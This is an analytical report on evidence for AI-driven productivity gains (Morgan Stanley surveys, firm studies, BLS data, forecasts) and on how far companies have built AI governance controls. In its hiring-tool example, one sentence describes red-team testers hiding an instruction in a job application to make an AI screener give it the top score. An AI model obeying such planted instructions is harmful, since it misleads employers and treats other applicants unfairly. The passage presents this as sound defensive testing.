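If a workplace became 10% more productive per hour and produced the same amount, it would need about 9% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.91). The Danish data on hours rule out an average cut of that size. Any large gain must therefore have gone into extra output, better work or a slower pace. Most chatbot users (85%) said they used the saved time for other tasks at work.

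Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether those other tasks made the companies more productive, because their data on company revenue stopped in 2022. This is the study's main weakness as evidence on productivity. Steady pay doesn't rule out higher productivity, because an employer can keep the gains instead of sharing them with staff. The records also end around the start of the 12 months covered by Morgan Stanley's first wave, so they don't directly contradict the executives' answers.

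Company records do raise doubts about one of the executives' answers. Executives in the first wave said AI had led them to cut or leave unfilled more early-career jobs than jobs at other levels. In Denmark, early-career employment in the affected occupations also fell, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Something other than the employer's own use of AI must have caused most of that decline. An executive who saw fewer junior staff and more AI in the same year could easily have assumed that AI caused the drop.

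### A 4% gain among European companies

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) measured productivity directly in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, using survey answers and accounts from more than 12,000 companies in the European Union and the United States. They found that adopting AI raised European companies' labour productivity by 4% on average, with no loss of jobs in the short run. The 4% is the total effect of adoption, not a yearly growth rate.

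Companies that adopt AI may be better run, so the researchers matched each European company with American companies similar in sector, size, investment intensity and other characteristics, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. They then used the share of those American companies that used AI to predict whether the European company would use it too. How well a French company is managed doesn't affect how many similar American companies use AI, so this prediction leaves out much of what makes individual adopters unusual.

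Suppose American companies similar to those in Group A use AI more than those similar to Group B. As a result, 40% of the European companies in Group A use AI, compared with 30% in Group B. After allowing for other known differences, output per worker is 0.4% higher in Group A. If AI is the only reason for the difference, a 10-percentage-point gap in adoption raised productivity by 0.4%, so adopting AI raises a company's productivity by 4% (0.4% ÷ 0.10).

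The weak point is the assumption that AI alone caused the 0.4% difference. Industries in which American companies adopt AI early may also have strong demand or better software on both sides of the Atlantic. The division magnifies even a small error of this kind. If something else caused half of the difference, the true effect of AI would be 2%.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment or software. If so, the net benefit to companies would be smaller than it seems, because they had to pay for the extra capital. The researchers cite the absence of job losses as support, which rules out staff cuts as the cause of the gain but not a rise in total factor productivity.

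Capital contributed much less to the gains that American finance chiefs reported. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues report that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at the smaller companies and 54% at the large ones. European adopters may have bought more of their technology outright, or the two teams may have measured capital differently.

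The gains were concentrated in medium and large companies, which were also more likely to use AI. According to Slashdot, 45% of large companies and 24% of small ones used it. Since most companies in both groups did not use AI, the average gain across all European companies would be well below 4%.

### What companies tell investors

Morgan Stanley reported the results of an AlphaWise search of what managers told investors on earnings calls and at conferences. In the second quarter of 2026, 24% of S&P 500 companies named a measurable benefit of AI, up from 14% a year earlier but unchanged from the first quarter. The share was 51% in information technology, 44% in communication services and 37% in financials, but only 9% in consumer staples, 7% in utilities and zero in materials.

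A mention is weak evidence of a gain because it can refer to something very small. A company with 50,000 employees might announce that AI had saved 10,000 hours of work in a year, a measurable benefit of 12 minutes per employee. AlphaWise would count this company the same as one that had cut its costs by 5%.

Managers also choose which results to announce. A company can mention its one successful AI project and leave out nine failures, and another may not report steady savings because it doesn't think they would interest investors. Technology companies have another reason to talk about AI, since many sell it. The rise from 14% to 24% could therefore mean that more companies are benefiting, that more are measuring the benefits, or that investors are asking about them more often.

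In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) tested whether companies that talked about using AI later became more productive. They used an AI model to search about 340,000 earnings calls for statements that a company was using or investing in AI, excluding general remarks about the technology. A company counted as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had never met this test, and compared their accounts.

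| Difference in yearly growth between adopters and similar companies | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (could be chance) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (could be chance) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (borderline) |

Over the whole period, talking about AI did not predict higher revenue per employee. Since ChatGPT's release, there is weak evidence that it does. The 95% confidence interval for the recent gain runs from about −0.1 to +3.3 percentage points a year, so even its upper end is far below 8%. About half of the gain came from slower employment growth rather than faster revenue growth.

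Clearer statements about AI were no better a guide to productivity. When Rice and Guerrini kept only the companies whose statements the AI model had classified with high confidence, revenue per employee looked worse over the whole period. If talk about AI were a good sign of productivity, the companies with the clearest statements should have had the strongest results.

The effect of using AI could be larger than these figures, because some of the comparison companies were probably using it without telling investors. By the end of 2025, about 35% of listed companies were saying on calls that they used AI, while Yotzov and colleagues found that around 70% of firms in four countries were using it. The figures could also overstate the effect. A company that plans to cut staff for other reasons may start talking about AI at the same time, and the cuts alone could raise its revenue per employee.

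## What industry and national statistics show

Output per hour at American businesses rose by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That figure includes every source of growth, not just AI. Some companies could have gained 8–12% from AI alone, but American business as a whole hardly could have.

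Productivity has grown faster in the past few years than in the 2010s, and most of the recent growth came from industries whose work AI could do or assist. Economists disagree about how much of this growth AI caused. Morgan Stanley's economists credit investment in AI equipment more than changes in how companies work.

### How statisticians calculate productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures productivity by dividing the inflation-adjusted output of nonfarm businesses by the hours people worked. According to the first estimate in the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output grew by 5.4% and hours by 0.5% in the third quarter of 2025, so productivity grew by 4.9% (1.054 ÷ 1.005 ≈ 1.049).

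These are annual rates, which show how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Productivity actually rose by about 1.2% in that quarter and by only 1.9% over the whole year. The latest quarterly figure, from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is also an annual rate, so productivity rose by about 0.9% in those three months. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3%.

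Productivity rises whenever output grows faster than hours worked, so the calculation doesn't identify a cause. *Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that output per hour in Britain rose by 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output grew by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%.

A change in the mix of jobs can have the same effect. Suppose an economy has ten programmers who each produce $400 an hour and 90 café workers who each produce $50. The average is $85. If nine café workers lose their jobs, the average rises by about 4% to $88.50, although no worker produces more per hour and the economy produces less in total.

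The US national accounts have no separate entry for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, so economists have to look for its effect indirectly, usually by comparing industries. The paper's baseline model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of other inputs.

### Morgan Stanley's own industry studies

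In April 2026, a team led by Michael Gapen, Morgan Stanley's chief US economist, compared output per employee across American industries. The 25% of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% productivity growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025, as Lichtenberg reported in *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (2026). A year earlier, they had contributed 0.7 points.

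Job cuts didn't explain the difference. Employment followed similar trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure, while output accelerated in the most exposed industries and slowed in the least exposed. But exposure is an estimate of what AI could do in an industry, not what companies use it for, and an exposed industry can grow quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

The team updated the study in November. The details below are second-hand, taken from the fullest public account, *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service Zhitong Caijing (智通财经). Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, and 12 highly exposed industries contributed 2.0 percentage points of that, or 83%. The article's headline rounds this up to nearly 90%.

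| Four quarters to | Contribution of highly exposed industries | Study |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.7 points | April |
| Mid-2025 | 1.4 points | November |
| End of 2025 | 1.7 points | April |
| Mid-2026 | 2.0 points | November |

The rise is steady, but the two studies may group industries differently, and later data revisions could have changed the older figures. Total growth was the same in the last two periods, so the contribution of all other industries fell from 0.7 points to 0.4.

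That is hard to reconcile with AlphaWise's first wave, in which carmakers, hauliers, supermarkets, property companies and health care companies reported an average gain of 11.5%. 智通财经 names software, data processing, banking and securities among the highly exposed industries, but none of AlphaWise's five. If all five belong to the medium- and low-exposure groups, they are in a large part of the economy that contributed only 0.4 points from all causes.

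The November study also found that employment had begun to fall in the highly exposed industries, which added to their productivity growth. The economists thought AI had probably contributed to job losses in software, data processing and commercial banking. They attributed losses in private education to other causes, including tighter federal rules and a shrinking young population. They considered output growth the main factor in the national figures and job replacement a minor one.

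Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found a similarly small effect. Employment in the most exposed industries ran about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). New jobs in AI-related construction roughly offset this shortfall.

Morgan Stanley's economists attribute the productivity gains mainly to capital deepening from building AI infrastructure, not to companies reorganising their work. The executives in the AlphaWise interviews instead described improvements in customer service, marketing and other everyday functions. In slides from May, Gapen, Coffin and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI should raise output per worker, "particularly with organizational change".

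### The industries that use AI most

Eric Basmajian, founder of EPB Research, compared the three sectors that economists generally count as the heaviest users of AI (information, professional services and finance) with the rest of the private economy. The three sectors produce about a quarter of private output with about 15% of the jobs. The last column multiplies each group's acceleration by its share of output to estimate roughly how much each contributed to the national pickup.

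| | Yearly growth in output per worker, 2005–22 | Yearly growth since the end of 2022 | Share of output | Contribution to the pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest AI users | 2.2% | 5% | 25% | 0.7 points |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% | 75% | 0.4 points |
| **Total** | **1.2%** | **2.3%** | | **1.1 points** |

About a third of the pickup therefore came from industries that use AI less. Among the heaviest users, growth was 2.8 points a year above trend. Even if AI caused all of that, the effect would be less than a third of the 9.6% reported in AlphaWise's second wave, which included software, banking and professional services.

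The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms, broadcasting and data centres, has grown fastest. According to calculations by Human Resources Director, its output rose by 35% from late 2022 to mid-2026 while its payrolls shrank by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50% (1.35 ÷ 0.90), and about a quarter of that increase came from having fewer workers.

Output per worker in the information sector grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). This is weaker evidence for gains of around 10% than it appears, because the sector had already averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about 6 points were unusual. The sector also employs just 1.8% of workers.

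Some of those 6 points probably came from selling AI rather than using it. A new data centre can produce a lot of computing with few workers, which raises the sector's output per worker even if its staff don't use AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI model makers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. A law firm's AI subscription adds to the software industry's sales whether or not the lawyers get more done.

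### How much the data-centre boom explains

Building data centres raises demand across the economy, and busier companies often produce more per worker. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the size of this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

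By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. If an American company buys a $10 million server system from Taiwan, investment rises by $10 million and imports rise by the same amount, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports.

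The rise in AI companies' share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend. With this effect included, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If employment rose by 0.3% as a result, output per worker rose by only about 0.3%. The boom began in mid-2024, so that works out to little more than 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year.

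Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*. That is much more than Furman found, but close to Furman's figure for the extra spending before subtracting imports, so the treatment of imports may explain much of the difference.

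Furman's simulation covers only demand. It leaves out any effect AI has on workers' productivity and anything the new equipment produces once it is running. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity directly, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

### More equipment, or heavier use of it

Imported servers still add to the equipment that Americans work with. If the extra spending rose steadily from zero to 1.3% of GDP over nine quarters, it would total about 1.5% of one year's GDP. Equipment that wears out in a few years has to earn perhaps 30% of its cost each year to be worth buying. At that rate, the new data centres would produce a little over 0.4% of GDP a year, or about 0.2 percentage points of growth for each year of the boom. This rough guess suggests that capital deepening explains part of the pickup, but probably not all of it.

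Other industries haven't had a similar investment boom. Furman found that private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment elsewhere. This could help explain why so much of the growth comes from a few industries.

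Axios reported in *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) that output per hour had risen by 2.5% in a year, compared with a 20-year average of 1.6%, but total factor productivity had barely changed. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, thinks businesses are mostly getting more from equipment they already had. Factories are running longer, hotels are filling more rooms and computer clusters are sitting idle less often.

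That is evidence against a large effect from AI, because a tool that let the same people produce more with the same equipment would raise total factor productivity. But AI can also increase how fully businesses use their existing capacity. Computer clusters are busy partly because customers want AI, and a hotel could use AI to set prices that fill more rooms. Tedeschi also found that industries with high AI adoption were already growing faster before the pandemic, when the tools they now use didn't exist.

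### Hiring, interest rates and timing

Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that US job creation and labour force growth were both close to zero during 2025. When employment hardly changes, almost all growth in output is growth in output per worker. Companies may have stopped hiring because AI lets them manage with fewer people, or because they had hired too many during the pandemic.

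John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that the American rise in productivity comes largely from the technology industry, where payrolls are flat or shrinking, according to Human Resources Director. The change began in 2022, when interest rates rose and before today's AI agents existed. There was little such change in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where companies can buy the same AI tools. A few weeks later, statisticians reported that British productivity grew 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which weakens the contrast. But since 2019, British output per hour has risen by only 8.8%, or about 1.2% a year.

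Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that most of the pickup came before companies widely used generative AI. The Kansas City Fed notes that the clear climb from the third quarter of 2022 coincides with the arrival of widely used AI tools. But ChatGPT came out only that November, and few companies could have reorganised their work around it within months.

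In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution to national productivity growth. The American think tank EIG also found a positive link, but described the results as mixed.

### When the data change

The BLS revises its figures as it receives better information, and the revisions can be as large as the effects economists are looking for.

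| Period | Estimate | Annual rate for the quarter | Growth over four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | First | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Revised | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The figures come from BLS releases reprinted in two Used Car News articles, *Productivity Jumped in Q4* and *Productivity Increased in Q4*. The yearly figure changed by 0.3 points. Furman's results imply that the data-centre and stock market booms added less than half that in a year.

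Earlier revisions had instead raised measured productivity, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. In March 2026, the economist Alex Imas took a large upward revision as a sign that AI's gains had reached the national figures. He had previously written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that they had not. The new numbers made faster growth more certain but did not show what had caused it.

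The size of the recent acceleration in American productivity growth also depends on the baseline. Productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The acceleration looks smaller when compared with the 20-year average of 1.6%. CSIS considers the evidence too thin to credit new technology with the acceleration.

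### Could users of AI have gained 10%?

Census Bureau surveys in late 2026 put the share of American businesses that use AI at about a quarter. If those businesses produced a quarter of national output and each became 10% more productive in a year, the national gain would be:

0.25 × 10% = 2.5%

Measured productivity growth from all causes was 2.1%. For Morgan Stanley's finding to fit that figure, productivity at all other businesses would have had to fall, and AI would have had to be the only thing making its users more productive. If productivity would otherwise have grown at its 20-year average of 1.6%, AI could have added only about 0.5 percentage points. Compared with the slower growth of 2013–19, it could have added 0.8 points. These contributions would imply an average gain of between 2% and about 3% for AI users.

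These limits aren't exact, because tariffs, an ageing workforce or a slump in construction could have made growth without AI weaker than in either period. But the simple version of the 10% claim holds only if growth without AI would have been negative.

A more realistic calculation has to allow for three things. Large companies are more likely to use AI, so the companies that use it account for a larger share of output than of businesses. Many of them apply AI to only part of their work. And the companies AlphaWise interviewed had probably gained more from AI than most.

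| Assumptions | Users' share of output | Average gain among users | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are the same size as other companies | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Users are larger | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Users are larger, and the 10% applies to 40% of their work | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Users are larger, but only a fifth gain 10% and the rest gain 1% | 50% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Users are larger, only a fifth gain 10% and the rest 1%, and both gains apply to 40% of their work | 50% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

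Allowing for company size doubles the implied national gain, which makes the 10% figure much harder to believe. Only the last row is consistent with the official figures, which leave room for a gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points. The inputs are assumptions, and this match doesn't prove them right, but it shows that large gains at some companies are compatible with a small national effect.

More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). That count includes companies with a single subscription, and Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Counting more light users raises AI users' share of output but lowers their average gain, so the national result need not change much.

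The finance chiefs' answers on revenue imply a gain of 0.6% across all companies, which would fit the official figures better than the 1.8% they perceived. A gain of 1.8% would leave only 0.3 points of growth for everything else in the economy.

### Forecasts for the next ten years

Economists disagree even more about the long run. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that, once companies had widely adopted generative AI, it could raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to a gain of about 16%.

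The two figures measure different things, but this explains little of the gap. If companies added equipment in line with their output, and capital's share is one-third as before, Acemoglu's 0.66% would become a labour productivity gain of about 1%.

Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu used a simple formula:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of work exposed to AI × share of that work where using AI pays × cost saving on it

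The middle column below has approximately his inputs. The last column has a set of larger inputs that would produce a gain of the size Briggs and Kodnani forecast.

| | Acemoglu | Larger inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed work where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 60% |
| Cost saving on that work | 14.4% | 30% |
| **Gain in total factor productivity over ten years** | **0.66%** | **about 11%** |
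| **Gain in labour productivity over ten years** | **about 1%** | **about 16%** |

Briggs and Kodnani derived their figure differently, by estimating that AI could take over about a quarter of current work and assuming that most people it displaced would find other productive jobs. If many stayed unemployed, output per worker could still rise, but the country would produce less than forecast.

Small changes to the inputs matter because the formula multiplies them. Doubling all three would raise Acemoglu's estimate eightfold, to 5.3%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with more optimistic inputs and reached a central estimate of about 0.7 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers to show how much the choice of inputs matters.

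AI's progress since then makes all three of Acemoglu's inputs look low. The estimates of exposed work date from the first year of ChatGPT, when AI mostly answered questions and drafted text. AI agents can now do programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours. The estimate of cost savings relied on early experiments with far weaker models, including the experiments described above with customer support agents and professional writers.

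AI also becomes worth using for more tasks as it gets cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task that takes $9 of computing today would take $1 in two years. Companies may spend some of the savings on stronger models, but only if the results are worth the money.

The formula also leaves out new products and discoveries, because it counts only savings on existing tasks. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and cite its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as an example. If AI helps find better drugs or batteries, the gains could eventually exceed what companies save on office work.

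An upper limit of 0.66% is no longer convincing. But better models don't establish the Goldman Sachs forecast either, because a model that can do a job adds nothing to productivity until a company uses it. Growth 1.5 points above the 20-year average would also be about 3.1% a year, one point more than the latest official figure.

Technology companies are investing as though large gains will come. The five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. This figure measures investors' expectations, and similar expectations have proved wrong before.

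### Why the gains could come late

The best-known example of a long delay is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, manufacturers arranged their machines around a central engine, which drove them through shafts and belts. Many of the first to electrify only replaced the engine with a motor. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that the large gains came after they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that integrating revolutionary technologies has historically taken a long time.

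The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that measured productivity can even fall during such a period, a pattern they called a J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, has applied it to AI.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a week. Five of them spend a year redesigning how the company works, so the other 95 make only 950 chairs a week. Measured productivity falls by 5%, because statisticians count the chairs but not the redesign. When the redesign is finished, the five go back to making chairs, and the 100 workers make 1,100 a week. Productivity appears to jump by 16% in a year, although the new methods improved it by only 10%.

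If American companies are still redesigning their work, the national figures understate what AI has done for them. But redesign lowers measured productivity growth only while the share of working hours spent on it is rising. If a country spends 1% of its working hours on redesign every year, its measured productivity is lower but grows at the same rate.

Brynjolfsson thinks the rising part of the productivity J-curve has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February on his argument that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the US was entering a "harvest phase". The revised official full-year figure for 2025 is 2.1%, about 1.6 times the 2013–19 average. That is an improvement but not a doubling, and the J-curve is only one of several possible explanations for it.

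The J-curve argument is also difficult to prove wrong, because it fits both weak growth, if companies are still reorganising, and strong growth, if they have finished. A better test would follow individual companies and record when they reorganised, how many hours it took and how their output changed afterwards. If the J-curve is right, the companies that reorganised first should become more productive than similar companies that bought the same tools but changed little else.

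It also offers limited support for Morgan Stanley's range. A company still in the costly early stage shouldn't yet have an 8–12% gain in output per worker. If its staff spend the time they save on learning and redesign, as Baslandze and colleagues suspect happened at the companies they surveyed, the executives' answers and the weak national figures could both be accurate.

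## How far companies have put AI controls in place

A company that reorganises its work around AI also has to decide who is responsible for AI's mistakes and how to catch them. Most large companies had started on this by spring 2026. Of the 200 executives the Institute surveyed, just under half said their company had fully assigned responsibility for AI, and fewer said it had finished putting in place the more specific controls on AI models.

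Other surveys suggest that companies often skip the controls they have. But most of those surveys come from firms that sell help with AI governance, and none shows whether controls raise or lower the gains from AI.

### Directors with AI skills

Morgan Stanley reported that 68% of S&P 500 boards have at least one non-executive director with AI skills, and 24% have at least three. Skills in older technical subjects are far more common. At least three directors have technology skills at 96% of companies, and information security skills at 80%.

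ISS tags a director as having AI skills if the company's disclosures show earlier experience with AI, machine learning or a related topic. Someone who spent ten years building fraud-detection models would qualify, but so might someone who once oversaw a small data project. The tag doesn't show how deep the experience was, or whether the director has ever questioned management about AI.

Companies also have a reason to describe their directors generously, because investors like to see expertise on a board. Some of the other tags are too common to be very informative. ISS gives 75% of all non-executive directors the technology tag, 82% the risk tag and 89% the financial tag. Only 13% of the directors with AI skills have been a chief technology officer.

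Most directors with AI skills (62%) joined their board in 2022 or earlier, about the same share as among all directors. ChatGPT was not yet in wide use, so companies are very unlikely to have recruited most of them for their knowledge of the tools now spreading through offices. Experience with older kinds of machine learning still helps directors ask about data and testing, and some will have kept up with the newer tools.

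These directors hold about 900 board seats, or 1.8 per company. If the seats were spread at random, roughly 85% of companies would have at least one such director, but only 68% do. The seats are therefore concentrated on some boards, and about a third of boards have no such director. Some companies may have deliberately recruited directors for their AI knowledge, or they may just write more detailed biographies.

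The ranking of sectors depends heavily on the cut-off.

| Sector | At least one director with AI skills | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 90% | 32% |
| Communication services | 85% | 15% |
| Information technology | 75% | 34% |
| All S&P 500 | 68% | 24% |
| Consumer staples | 50% | 22% |
| Energy | 43% | 0% |

Communication services has the second-highest share of companies with at least one such director and the second-lowest share with three or more. The Institute's summary lists it among the weakest sectors, but it would rank near the top if one well-informed director were considered enough.

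The Institute also found that 46% of directors with AI skills sit on the audit committee, 42% on the compensation committee and 39% on the nominating committee. This even spread probably reflects how boards fill committees in general, since around 45% of all non-executive directors sit on each of them. The Institute suggests it may mean that boards see AI as more than a matter of risk.

A board's actions are a better guide to its oversight than its members' past experience. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders in February and March 2026. According to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026), 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, but 48% had not set expectations for how the company should govern AI. At least 23% (75 + 48 − 100) therefore approved investments without setting those expectations. Some of those boards may well include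 directors with AI skills.

### Eight measures at 200 companies

The 200 executives came from the Institute's wider survey on corporate sustainability. To qualify, they had to make decisions on their company's AI governance or know its strategy thoroughly. Many work in roles removed from the AI systems, with 26% in strategy, 20% in marketing and communications and 17% in business development or sales. A marketing director, for example, may know that the company has a testing policy but not how often employees follow it.

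| Measure | Fully in place | In progress | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, compliance or audit staff with a dedicated role on AI | 47% | 42% | 11% |
| Board or executive committee with a defined remit on AI | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Senior executive responsible for overseeing AI | 46% | 45% | 9% |
| Inventory of AI models, each with an owner | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| Testing before use | 41% | 38% | 21% |
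| Standards for model design and data use | 39% | 38% | 23% |
| Risk tiers that determine the controls required | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Structured challenge to find unintended risks | 27% | 50% | 23% |

With 200 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the order of the first six rows could be due to chance. The Institute's figures by sector average 33% for testing and 41% for risk tiers, the reverse of its totals in the fifth and seventh rows. It seems to have swapped either the sector figures or the totals, so testing before use may be less common than the reported total of 41%.

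Assigning responsibility for AI is easier than making an inventory of it. A company can name a senior executive in one board meeting, but an inventory requires someone to find every AI system in every department, including those that suppliers have added to software the company already uses.

Model controls vary widely by sector. In financials, technology, health care and communication services, 59% of companies have a complete model inventory, compared with 32% in energy, materials, utilities, industrials and real estate, and 25% among consumer companies. The shares for structured challenge, in the same order, are 38%, 18% and 25%. Only 40 consumer companies took part, so each 25% figure represents about ten companies, but the 27-point gap in inventories between the two larger groups is too wide to be due to chance.

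Banks had a head start on AI controls because they have tested credit and trading models for decades. A supermarket chain that starts using AI to set prices or screen job applicants may have no team that has ever tested a model.

### What each control does for a hiring tool

To see what the controls add, suppose a retail chain buys an AI tool that scores applications for store manager jobs. Each year 2,000 people apply, and recruiters read only the 400 highest-scoring applications.

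The *inventory* lists the tool, the data it reads and the person responsible for it, here the head of recruitment. Without it, three regional offices could each buy a different tool, and head office wouldn't know that AI was rejecting applicants.

*Design and data standards* limit what the tool may use. The chain might allow work history but exclude home addresses, because an address can reveal a lot about an applicant's income or ethnic background.

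A tool's *risk tier* determines how much checking it needs. The chain puts this tool in the top tier because it affects people's livelihoods. A tool that summarises internal meetings would go in the bottom tier and might need only an entry in the inventory.

*Testing* happens before the tool scores any real applicants. The chain runs the tool on last year's applications, 300 of which recruiters had judged suitable. Of those 300, the tool passes 192 of the 240 people with an unbroken work history (80%) but only 24 of the 60 who took a year or more off (40%). The chain would have missed this gap if it had looked only at the overall pass rate, which looks acceptable at 72% (216 of 300).

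In the *structured challenge*, people outside the project look for problems that the tests weren't designed to find. They might hide an instruction in an application to give it the top score, or ask what happens once most applicants use AI to match their applications to the job advertisement and the scores no longer separate good candidates from bad ones.

Only 27% of companies have structured challenge fully in place, so at most 27% have all five controls ready to use on a hiring tool. The true share is probably lower, because some of those companies will not have finished all of the other four.

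Most companies also rely on people to catch what the controls miss. Morgan Stanley found that 69% tell employees to refer AI's output for separate human review in higher-risk situations, such as employment. When asked which guidance was most important, 41% of executives chose human review, while 17% chose the next most popular answer, that staff should use only AI tools the company has approved. Only 11% of companies ban AI altogether in some situations.

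Human review can fail if the company applies it in the wrong place. Recruiters at the retail chain already read the 400 best-scoring applications, but this doesn't help suitable people among the other 1,600. The chain would have to check some of those too. If recruiters read 100 of them at random and found five good candidates, the tool would probably be rejecting about 80 good candidates a year.

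### Data risks today, execution risks later

90% of the executives said data risks (privacy, cybersecurity and discrimination) are a material AI risk today, and 56% called them the biggest. Legal risk came second, with 11% calling it the biggest. Only 5% expect data to be their biggest risk in two to three years, while 35% expect it to be regulation and legal duties and 32% expect it to be execution risks.

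In all, 32% of executives expect their biggest risk to be one of execution. That includes 16% who chose adopting AI at the wrong pace or failing to earn a return on it, 8% who chose overseeing decisions made by AI, 5% who chose relationships with suppliers, and 3% who chose connecting AI to older systems.

A fall from 56% to 5% is hard to believe as a forecast. AI agents need access to more company data than chatbots do, and in EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past 12 months. Executives asked about the future may have named something new, or assumed that a problem they were already working on would soon be solved.

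Apart from complex regulation, the most common obstacles to better governance were the difficulty of understanding AI models (57%) and a lack of skills in managing their risks (54%). 45% said suppliers weren't open enough about risk. The retail chain would have this problem if the supplier of its hiring tool refused to explain which parts of an application affect the score.

Among internal problems, a lack of skills was the main barrier for 14% of executives, pressure to adopt AI quickly for 11%, and a lack of resources for 4%. The Institute concludes that respondents generally feel well resourced, although 32% listed insufficient resources as one of their barriers. Only 7% said senior managers weren't paying enough attention, but many respondents were presumably senior managers themselves.

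### Whether governance lags behind adoption

The claim that governance lags can mean either that companies use AI before they finish their controls or that the gap between use and control is growing. The Institute ran its survey only once, so the results can support only the first claim.

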